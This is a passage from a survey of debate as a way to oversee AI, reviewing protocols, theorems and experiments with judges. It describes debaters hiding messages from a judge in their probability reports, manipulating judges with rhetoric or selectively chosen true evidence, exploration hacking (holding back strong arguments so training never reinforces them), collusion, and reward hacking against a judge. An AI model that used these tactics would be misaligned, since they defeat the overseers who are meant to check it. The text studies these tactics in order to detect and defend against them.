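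The larger drawback is that the AI must write out its full argument. The protocol covers any problem whose solution a patient person could verify by reading a complete argument of polynomial length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument a human can judge may be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. For a large change to a computer program, the coder would have to supply documentation that answers every possible objection in advance. The original debate protocol avoided this by exploring a single path through the argument.

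### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* goes back to exploring one path but changes who has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out the rules in a blog post:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and bets that Bob's figure is too high or too low.
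4. That subclaim becomes the new claim. The players repeat the process until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide.

Alice gains points when Bob's estimates prove wrong in the direction she named and loses points otherwise. Bob's score is the opposite of hers. The stakes more than double each round, so a correct late bet outweighs all earlier rounds combined.

Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion in ten steps, all of which must hold. Exactly one step is false, but neither player knows which. In the original debate, Bob would have to guess the false step. Now he can give each step a probability of 90% and the conclusion a probability of 0. These probabilities are consistent, and Alice can't gain by betting against any of them because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Her expected score is about zero, less than she would get by arguing honestly for something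 true.

But Bob can give the same numbers when all ten steps are true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on each step. With a hundred steps, he would be only one point off on each, and Alice would have almost nothing to bet on. The theorem therefore requires *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not greatly affect the conclusion. This rules out long arguments in which every step must be true, including most mathematical proofs in their usual form. It allows arguments from many independent pieces of evidence, where one or two mistakes make little difference. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that any claim with enough independent evidence has a stable argument for it.

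If Alice cannot find a stable argument, she loses even when she is right. The designers accept some loss of completeness to keep soundness because they consider it safer for the judge to get no answer than a false one.

Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. The proof constructs his strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself and adjusting his estimates whenever she finds a profitable bet. Alice therefore has to commit first, which makes the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. Soundness holds only on average over a range of questions, so a lie may succeed on a small fraction of them. The protocol covers problems where both a "yes" and a "no" have proofs that someone with access to human judgement could check, as long as Alice can find a stable way to break them down.

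An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given that others are true. The July 2026 version instead uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the error.

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented under the 2025 post. She was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should be a "substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for this kind of oversight. She had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness. A judge can easily get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then loses the honest arguments that look the same. As she reads it, the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She thinks obfuscated arguments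 may still turn out to be rare in practice, because they are hard to construct or because a compact, stable argument usually exists for anything the debaters know. Otherwise, someone may find a protocol that can determine whether the debaters could have found a flaw if there were one.

Geoffrey Irving agreed with her, and added that most debate experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. The stability condition does make the disagreement depend on something researchers could measure, which is how often true answers to important questions have stable arguments, but nobody in that exchange offered an estimate. Researchers have also tried to train models in this way, which tests whether training can reach the equilibrium but not how common stable arguments are.

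Irving also acknowledged that the theory depends on Bob knowing whatever Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may make arguments that Bob can't rebut. Using copies of one model for both roles avoids this problem.

### A penalty for fragile arguments

Chen, Li and Xun, who had repaired the theorem, went on to design simpler rules with Jonah Brown-Cohen. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, drop the betting and have Bob test how fragile Alice's argument is. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote. Then at each level:

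1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. If her answers don't add up to her original claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how easily errors in the sub-claims could overturn the conclusion. If the result is above an agreed limit, ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation. The players then debate that sub-claim.

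After d levels the judge checks the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

Li and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes a social science paper. Alice defends a statistical assumption in it, and everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the sound published papers on the subject support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If there is in fact no majority, the real share is at most one half, so she has wrongly counted at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of the papers as supporting it. Bob can pick a paper at random from the two thirds that she counts, without having read any of them, and his chance of picking a misreported one is at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

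Suppose the dispute about that paper depends on a similar vote, and so does the dispute below it. Over three levels, Bob's chance of leading the judge to a false claim is at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. That is low for a single run, but an honest Alice never loses, so one loss shows that she lied. After 293 runs, the chance of catching a lie reaches 99%. Each run uses one human judgement, whereas checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, if each vote were among 99 papers.

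If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Over three such levels his chance would fall to 1 in 125,000, and he would need about 576,000 runs to have a 99% chance of finding the error. With the limit set at 4, Bob can win without searching for it by showing that the argument is too fragile, whether or not the 50 papers are sound. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable when the evidence rests on fuzzy human judgements, because nobody should trust a conclusion that depends on every one of those judgements being right.

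Bob's calculation uses *fractional block sensitivity*, which is the smallest total weight that can be spread over the sub-claims so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a weight of at least 1. When 66 of 99 papers support the claim, overturning it takes 17 errors, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is about 3.9. When 50 of 99 support it, one error is enough, so each of the 50 gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50. Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she has misreported are enough to overturn it, so they have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them at each level, and at least a 1/ρ^d chance of doing so at all d levels.

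This gives stronger guarantees than prover–estimator debate for the same class of problems. Following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy for both players, and the guarantee holds for every question instead of on average. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable as a result. But the benefit depends on running the debate many times for each answer. In a single run of the three-level example, an honest Alice always wins and a lying Alice can win with a probability of up to 63/64, so a developer who rewarded her for each run separately would give her very little reason to be honest.

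They also prove that no other protocol can do much better. If every split in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then for any checking method, some set of human answers reverses the conclusion but differs from the original answers only on questions the method rarely asks. A method that asks m questions has at most an m/ρ^d chance of detecting the difference. To be right 99% of the time when ρ = 4 and d = 3, it needs at least 63 questions. The protocol uses more, with 293 runs, but both numbers grow with ρ^d. The limit applies even if Bob is honest, works with the judge and can see the whole argument.

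The proof assumes that the checker can only put questions to human judgement and see the answers. Li and colleagues suggest two ways around the limit. A protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their own protocol doesn't do. Or it might exploit some known structure in human judgement, although they doubt that anyone could get full access to its workings, since that would be like reading its source code.

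Bob now acts more like an auditor than an opponent. He measures how fragile the argument is and chooses at random what to check, without ever having to notice an error. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes him. It objects that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and shows that a single prover is enough when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. According to Li and colleagues, this condition is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity. The single-prover method also requires the whole computation to be laid out at the start, whereas Alice can build her argument as the debate goes on. Still, both results suggest that when arguments are robust, random checks can serve most of the competitor's purpose.

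| Protocol | What the honest players must compute | When honesty wins | Problems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Anything; both have unlimited power | Under optimal play | All of PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2024) | Slightly more than solving the problem once | Dominant strategy | Those with a full written argument that a human could check |
| Prover–estimator debate (2025, corrected 2026) | Alice: a stable argument and its answers. Bob: moderately more than Alice | Stackelberg equilibrium, on average over questions | Those with checkable proofs of "yes" and "no" and a stable argument |
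| Block-sensitivity debate (2026) | Alice: a robust argument and its answers. Bob: its fragility | Dominant strategy, on every question, with repeated runs | The same class as prover–estimator debate |

### True evidence that misleads

These theorems are all about whether the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a debater can honestly argue for the right verdict and still steer the judge. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. Alice can prove this with any of several sets of true evidence. If she wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance, she can choose a set that suggests that cause. Bob gains nothing by objecting, because the verdict is correct and he would still lose.

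Their mathematics concerns the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports probabilities. The judge has to allow for some error in her reports, so she can hide a message in them by pushing each one slightly up or down. They prove that if each push is small enough, her chance of winning hardly changes. But with a push of size Δ at each of T steps, the judge's information about the hidden message grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the message is nearly complete. With K = 1, the largest push that their theorem allows is about 0.0004, so, leaving aside constant factors, the message would take several million steps to get through. In their model, the danger therefore lies in very long debates, or in debates where the judge tolerates larger errors.

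The theorems measure how much the judge could learn about something outside the question. They don't show that the judge would come to believe anything false, and the hidden message might be true. The bridge example is more worrying than the proofs, because choosing among true facts gives a debater much more freedom than adjusting decimals.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also let Bob object when Alice's reports lean in one direction over a window of W rounds. The smallest lean he can prove shrinks in proportion to 1/√W, so a window four times as long catches a lean half as large. In their analysis, a debater with a larger lean than that wins at most 1 time in 150, while an unbiased debater with a true claim wins at least 3 times in 5. The check requires more work from the judge, and it tests only the average, so Alice could evade it by pushing half of her reports up and half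 down in a pattern.

### What a safety case would need besides the proofs

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched such an argument for a model trained with debate. They imagine an AI company using the model for its own research. One copy answers developers' questions and can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends out something like a research paper, and is then reset.

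The proofs supply one part of the argument: if both debaters play close to their best, the model's answers match those of a much longer process in which human judges consider every branch of the debate. The rest depends on premises that no theorem about debate establishes:

- Training actually reaches the equilibrium. The best evidence that UK AISI can offer is that computers can solve small Stackelberg games quickly when every strategy fits in a table, which isn't true of language models.
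- The debaters don't hold back. A model might avoid trying a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it, a behaviour known as *exploration hacking*. There is no reliable way yet to rule this out. One proposal is to freeze Alice, keep training Bob, and see whether her reward falls.
- The questions that matter have stable arguments. The sketch leaves the space for evidence on this point empty.
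- Considering every branch would lead to the truth. Some truths may be knowable only through experience with many examples, and no step-by-step argument would establish them. A debater might also define a term one way in one branch and another way in the next, which prover–estimator debate doesn't prevent.
- The human answers are good enough. Random mistakes should average out during training, but shared biases won't. The proofs offer no help here, because they take the human's answer at the last step as the standard of correctness. In practice, a model trained to imitate people would give most of those answers, so it has to be accurate too, and must not collude with the debaters.
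- Training continues while the model is in use. Otherwise the model could behave well in training and differently afterwards, or meet new kinds of questions and make more mistakes.
- A few mistakes can't do serious harm. The sketch assumes that every remaining error is as damaging as possible, as if the model had planned it. If a model takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1%, the developer has to show that about ten well-chosen bad actions wouldn't be enough to sabotage the research.

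UK AISI doesn't believe that anyone could make a strong case like this with current techniques. Even with better techniques, the argument wouldn't apply to a system that could cause a disaster with a single action, because the premise about harm is false for such a system.

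## Experiments with existing models arguing before a judge

Debate can supply good rewards only if reading a debate helps judges decide more accurately. Researchers can test this without training any models by having existing language models argue about questions with known answers, showing the transcripts to a weaker judge, and comparing the verdicts with the answer key. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. If judges are right more often after a debate than after a consultancy, the opponent's arguments presumably helped.

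The debates in these experiments are mostly free-form. Debaters write what they like within a length limit, without having to split a claim into subclaims or bet on the parts. The theorems about debate therefore don't apply directly to these debates. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this format.

These experiments can't show what debaters would learn if they were trained with the judge's verdicts as their reward. The wrong answers in them are either the models' own mistakes or positions that the experimenters assigned. Neither kind has been selected over thousands of training rounds for fooling this particular judge, as a learned exploit would be.

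Untrained models can also be bad at arguing for wrong answers, which makes the judge's job too easy. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people who couldn't program judged debates about what a piece of code would output. The team dropped it after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wouldn't argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

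Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with a weaker model as judge. Before the debates, they established which side each model favoured by asking it repeatedly and in different words. The models won more often when they defended the side they already favoured. This supports the idea that lying is a handicap in debate, but that handicap would not protect against a debater that sincerely believes something false.

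### Hiding a text from the judge, or giving the judge less ability

The first successful experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, who argued about a story before a judge who hadn't read it. Judges were right more often after a debate than after a consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates between copies of GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 76% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Quanta Magazine reported that model judges were right 76% of the time when the debaters were optimized for persuasion, and 54% of the time without a debate.

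In these experiments, an honest debater could often win by producing the right quotation. That is useful, but a quotation can't help a judge who fails because the reasoning is too hard. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge could see everything but was less capable. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The advantage also shrinks on the story questions when the judge can read the story, which suggests that some of the original gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

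Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 result in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate. So as models improve, debate's lead over consultancy can grow even if debate judges get no better at finding the truth.

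### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues wanted to know when an opponent helps a judge who can see the whole problem. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem.
2. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, reads the solution and states whether it agrees.
3. Both make two rounds of speeches, writing at the same time so that neither gets the last word.
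4. A weaker model decides whether the solution is right.

They compared this with *open consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. Neither version requires a model to argue for a position it rejects, which makes open consultancy a stronger baseline than the usual one.

The problems were 976 competitive programming tasks and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Some of the gaps in ability were large. On the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% alone, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

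The team scored judges by *macro-F1* instead of accuracy. The F1 score for a label such as "correct" combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with the share of cases deserving the label that receive it. Macro-F1 averages the scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 60% of solutions are right and a judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 60%, but its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

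The May 2026 paper covers five pairings of debater and judge. In June the team added three more on competition mathematics. "Solution only" in this table means the judge read the proposer's solution with no speeches for or against it.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
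| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

In the first three rows, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points. Debate's advantage for the larger Qwen pair on code fell to 7.3 points when the team gave the judge a simpler prompt, because the judge then did better after consultancy. The team treats the lower figure as the reliable one. The other two code pairings showed no effect. With mathematics included, the team counts gains on five of the eight pairings.

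The mathematics results look weaker when debate is compared with the "solution only" column, where the judge just reads the solution. Debate still gains 15 to 19 points in the first three rows, but the larger Qwen pair's gain on mathematics shrinks from about 15 points to 5, and the gpt-oss gain disappears. In those cases, much of debate's apparent benefit arose because consultancy had talked the judge into approving wrong solutions.

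A reader objected online that macro-F1 favours any judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, even if it is guessing. The team responded with other measures. In the first three rows, plain accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points, and the average of accuracy on right solutions and accuracy on wrong ones rose by 13 to 14. The gains are therefore real, though smaller when measured by plain accuracy.

The gains came mostly from catching wrong solutions. In the pairings that benefited in the May paper, judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points after a debate, and they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In the illustrative model of incentives, a critic with this effect raises q, the chance of overturning a bad answer, and barely changes s, the chance of overturning a good one. The critic might show the judge an input on which the code fails, or an example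 grid that breaks the proposed rule.

Elasky and colleagues find that two conditions separate the successes from the failures in the five original pairings:

- *The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.* Its macro-F1 has to exceed what the judge scores from the solution alone. For gpt-oss on code the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and for the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better.
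- *The judge must check what the critic says.* The team reviewed transcripts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. In full debates, the judges that benefited did so in 91 to 100% of the correct verdicts reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate, when it tended to summarize the two positions. For the smallest Qwen judge the rate fell from 67% to 53%.

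The judge gains only if the critic checks solutions better than the judge does. A more obvious predictor, whether the critic is better at checking solutions than at producing them, failed because this was true of all five of the stronger models, yet not every critic helped.

Both conditions held in three pairings and failed in two, so the results don't show which matters more, or whether both just reflect how capable the models are. The evidence that judges check is also mixed. Where debate helped, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) fell from 0.88 to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is unavoidable because critics make mistakes on harder problems. Still, the team concludes that judges were probably rubber-stamping much of the time, which is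 safe only if the developer can trust the critic without a judge.

Rebuttals did not help the judges. Those who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did about as well as those who read the full exchange, and the two formats led to the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases in the pairings that benefited. In theory, debate is powerful because each reply narrows the dispute until a weak judge can settle it. Here, the benefit came from a single independent check. The critic was also not an opponent in the usual sense, because it was free to agree and was not rewarded for objecting. These results are therefore good evidence for the value of a second opinion from a better-informed model, but provide little evidence about what happens when two systems compete. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals would be more useful in training.

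A second opinion from the proposer, or from a copy that takes its side, works less well than debate. On the code problems, adding another consultant didn't close the gap, so debate's benefit didn't come only from giving the judge more text. But all of the judges came from the same model family as their critics and may have shared some of their errors.

### Human judges with opinions of their own

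People usually come to a debate with existing beliefs, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) built its experiment around this. The researchers wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. There was no hidden text. The study recruited 507 people online and divided them among five conditions, each balanced between people who started with a broadly correct view of the subject and people who started with a false one.

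Among the 92 people who read a debate alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 correct) to 57.6% (53 correct). The headline result therefore depends on a net change of 15 people. After a consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group. It finished about nine points above that group, and less than eight points above the 50% expected from guessing. People do seem to have learned from the debates, but the study is too small to show how much.

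Accuracy rose from 61% to 74% when the experimenters kept only the answers that judges gave with at least 75% confidence after a debate. A majority vote of several people was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, and weighting the votes by confidence raised the second figure to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards made no difference.

The results for model judges were less consistent. Without any instructions about what to believe, most of the proprietary models already chose the true claim at least 85% of the time, which left little room for debate to improve their accuracy. With debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, had the worst result, falling from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is about as accurate as random guessing.

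To imitate people with false beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold one. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true claim 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that sticks to an assigned belief may be obeying its instructions rather than failing to follow the argument. The drop for Gemma when it was given no belief to hold is better evidence that debate can mislead a weak judge.

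Discussion could lead panels of models away from the right answer, a problem that voting by people avoided. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, when only one judge had the right answer, it gave that answer up during discussion 25.8% of the time. When only one judge had the wrong answer, it corrected itself just 17.7% of the time. When the rules forced the three to agree, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Discussion did improve accuracy in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

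### What rhetoric can do when the facts stay the same

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about people. They generated 68 debates from four detective stories. In each debate, one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had the same facts. In 64 of the debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. The rewrites made the speeches longer, added professional-sounding jargon, included logical fallacies, or relied on whatever the judge had heard first (anchoring). Half of the rewrites helped the side that was right and half the side that was wrong.

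Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit, earning a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. The rewriting moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant alone, so the study shows that this kind of rewriting works but not which technique works best.

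The effect is probably larger than a typical attempt would produce, because the experimenters screened the debates. They showed each rewritten version to six language models and kept regenerating it until at least one model moved toward the rewritten side and none moved away. But a debater in training would get far more feedback than this on what works on its judge. The experimenters also rewrote only one side at a time. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel out, leaving the judge with a worse debate but no systematic bias toward either side.

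Speaking order seems to have mattered more than the rewriting. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Since there were only two suspects, they sided with the first speaker almost as often when that speaker was wrong (59%) as when that speaker was right (63%). However, there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so the difference may partly come from some cases being easier than others.

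Carro and colleagues (2025) found the opposite bias in their model judge. When debaters took turns, it favoured the one who spoke second and so had the last word. Either bias would reward a debater for its place in the speaking order. Developers can reduce the problem by having both sides write simultaneously and showing the judge the speeches in both orders.

Noticing the manipulation seemed to help participants resist it. The 88 who could identify the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among the 242 who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Both results are correlations, and more careful readers may just have done better at everything. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues suggest trying checklists that make judges assess the evidence and the logic before they vote,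 as some researchers have proposed for courts.

The two studies of human judges conflict less than their titles suggest. Carro and colleagues measured people's beliefs before and after a debate on subjects where they were often misinformed, so a few relevant facts could correct them. The detective study didn't take a measurement before the debate or include a consultancy comparison, so it can't show whether its debates helped or hurt overall. It varied the style of an argument while keeping the facts fixed, and found that style matters. Its cases were also difficult, because for each story the experimenters chose as the rival the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. Debate can give people useful facts and still leave them open to rhetoric. Training would reward facts or rhetoric depending on which wins more verdicts, but neither study trained a model.

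Checking a system's claims without an opponent can go wrong as well. *Confirmation bias* reports experiments in which people researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Michael and colleagues noted in 2023 that their judges started with no strong opinion, so their successful debate experiments did not test for this kind of bias.

### Letting the debaters agree

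One response to debaters who persuade instead of inform is to stop making them compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that borrows from human mediation. Two strong models give different answers to a question. Each reads the other's argument, looks for the *crux* (the premise or step on which the disagreement depends), and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this until they agree or run out of turns. A weaker judge then reads the transcript and answers the question. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

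The comparison puts debate at a disadvantage in ways that matter for its use as a safeguard. The study kept only questions on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debate condition, neither model could change its answer, so the judge always had to choose between one right answer and one wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%, and judges scored 49.2% after a debate. Debate apparently didn't help them, but the questions had already divided two strong models. Each debater was also defending an answer it had come up with itself, so the handicap that Carro and colleagues (2025) measured in models arguing against their own beliefs would have been small or absent.

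Under Disagreement Resolution, the models often spare the judge the choice. Leaving out small error terms, Jiang and colleagues write the judge's accuracy as

accuracy ≈ P(both end on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) · q

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right side of an unresolved dispute. Suppose that out of 100 disputes, 50 end with both models on the right answer, 25 end with both on the wrong one, and 25 stay unresolved. A judge who accepts every agreement and flips a coin for the rest scores 62.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a score of about 62% doesn't require a judge who understands anything. One of the paper's theorems makes the same point: when the models usually reach agreement, accuracy depends mainly on them and only weakly on the judge.

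That is an advantage if both models are honest, which Jiang and colleagues assume. They say that with dishonest models, their method and debate are similarly vulnerable. This is doubtful, at least when only one model is dishonest. In a debate, the honest model keeps objecting until the end, so the judge always hears the objection. In Disagreement Resolution, the dishonest model can persuade the honest one to adopt its answer, and then nobody objects and the judge approves. Two dishonest models can agree on something false, which is the reason Irving and colleagues gave for wanting pure conflict.

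The comparison fairly tests how two cooperative models can best combine what they know. For a developer who already trusts both models, letting them change their minds seems clearly better than making each defend its first answer. But the comparison doesn't test whether competition exposes a system that tries to win by exploits, since no such system took part.

### As the gap in ability grows

The experiments so far compare only a few debaters and judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes with the difference in ability between the overseer (the Guard) and the system it oversees (the Houdini). They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. The four games they tested were debate, the party game Mafia, a game about finding backdoors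 in code, and a war game.

In debate, both debaters were Houdinis and the judge was the Guard. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Judges did better as their general ability increased, while the debaters' results stayed flat regardless of ability. This would be expected when the debaters are equally capable, since a more persuasive liar also faces a more persuasive opponent. Engels and colleagues see the result as a promising sign that a specialized overseer could cope with extremely persuasive systems.

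The study also considers *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain works only if every step works. If each of five steps independently worked 90% of the time, the whole chain would work 59% of the time. For a given gap in Elo, debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but according to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, success in every game declined as the overseen system grew stronger.

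The debate results assume that both debaters really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues set aside the possibility that they wouldn't. The flat line for debaters depends on this assumption, because if two strong models stopped contradicting each other, the judge would have to assess both without help from either.

A single scale of ability also doesn't fully explain how debates affect judges. Carro and colleagues estimated that the gap in ability between debaters and judges was widest when the judges were humans or small open models. Yet Gemma's accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points after it read the debates, while the accuracy of people who read debates from the same set rose by 16.

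## Experiments that train debaters against a fixed judge

Before training, a debater's arguments aren't tailored to the judge. If developers reward it based on the judge's verdicts, it learns to use the arguments that win, including any that exploit the judge.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small Llama 3 model to argue about short stories before a judge that could read only the passages the debaters quoted. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had tuned on human verdicts. The training compared pairs of speeches for the same side and made the model more likely to write the kind that left the judge more confident in that side. Afterward, the judge chose the right answer 4 percentage points more often, whereas earlier attempts to train debaters had produced no significant gain. When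 the researchers trained a consultant to persuade the same judge unopposed, the judge did not become more accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

The experimenters told each debater which answer to defend, so one of the two always had to argue for a wrong answer. The study could show that training made debates more useful to a judge, but not that it improved a model's own answers. A developer trying to prevent reward hacking needs the model's own answers to improve.

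### How Google DeepMind trained Alice and Bob

In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, Alice chooses its own answer. Kenton and colleagues started from a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge alone solves about 67% of the problems held out of training. Alice began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

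Training repeats these steps:

1. Alice reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, which is the same set of weights with a different prompt, reads the problem and the visible solution. It also reasons in private, then writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A longer critique costs Bob some of its reward.
3. The judge reads everything visible and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. The votes set the rewards, r for Alice and 1 − r for Bob.
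4. The training algorithm updates the shared weights, using solutions for about half of each batch and critiques for the other half. The judge stays frozen.

When Bob is learning, the system samples several critiques of the same solution to find which one does best against it.

These rewards do not depend on the answer key. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained Alice against the judge alone, and also with the answer key as the reward. The answer-key run gives a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

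### Measuring whether the judge still works

To detect reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues track the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the answer key:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

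This table shows three invented judges, each facing 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 81% | 0.53 |
| Hacked by the solver | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Hacked by the critic | 14 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 43% | 0.21 |

The solver's hacking lowers the judge's accuracy by only nine points, because most answers are right and a judge that accepts nearly everything is still usually correct. But the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls by more than half. MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject nearly everything, so a drop in MCC can be a sign of hacking by either player.

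### What the critic changed

| What Alice's reward came from | Training runs | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
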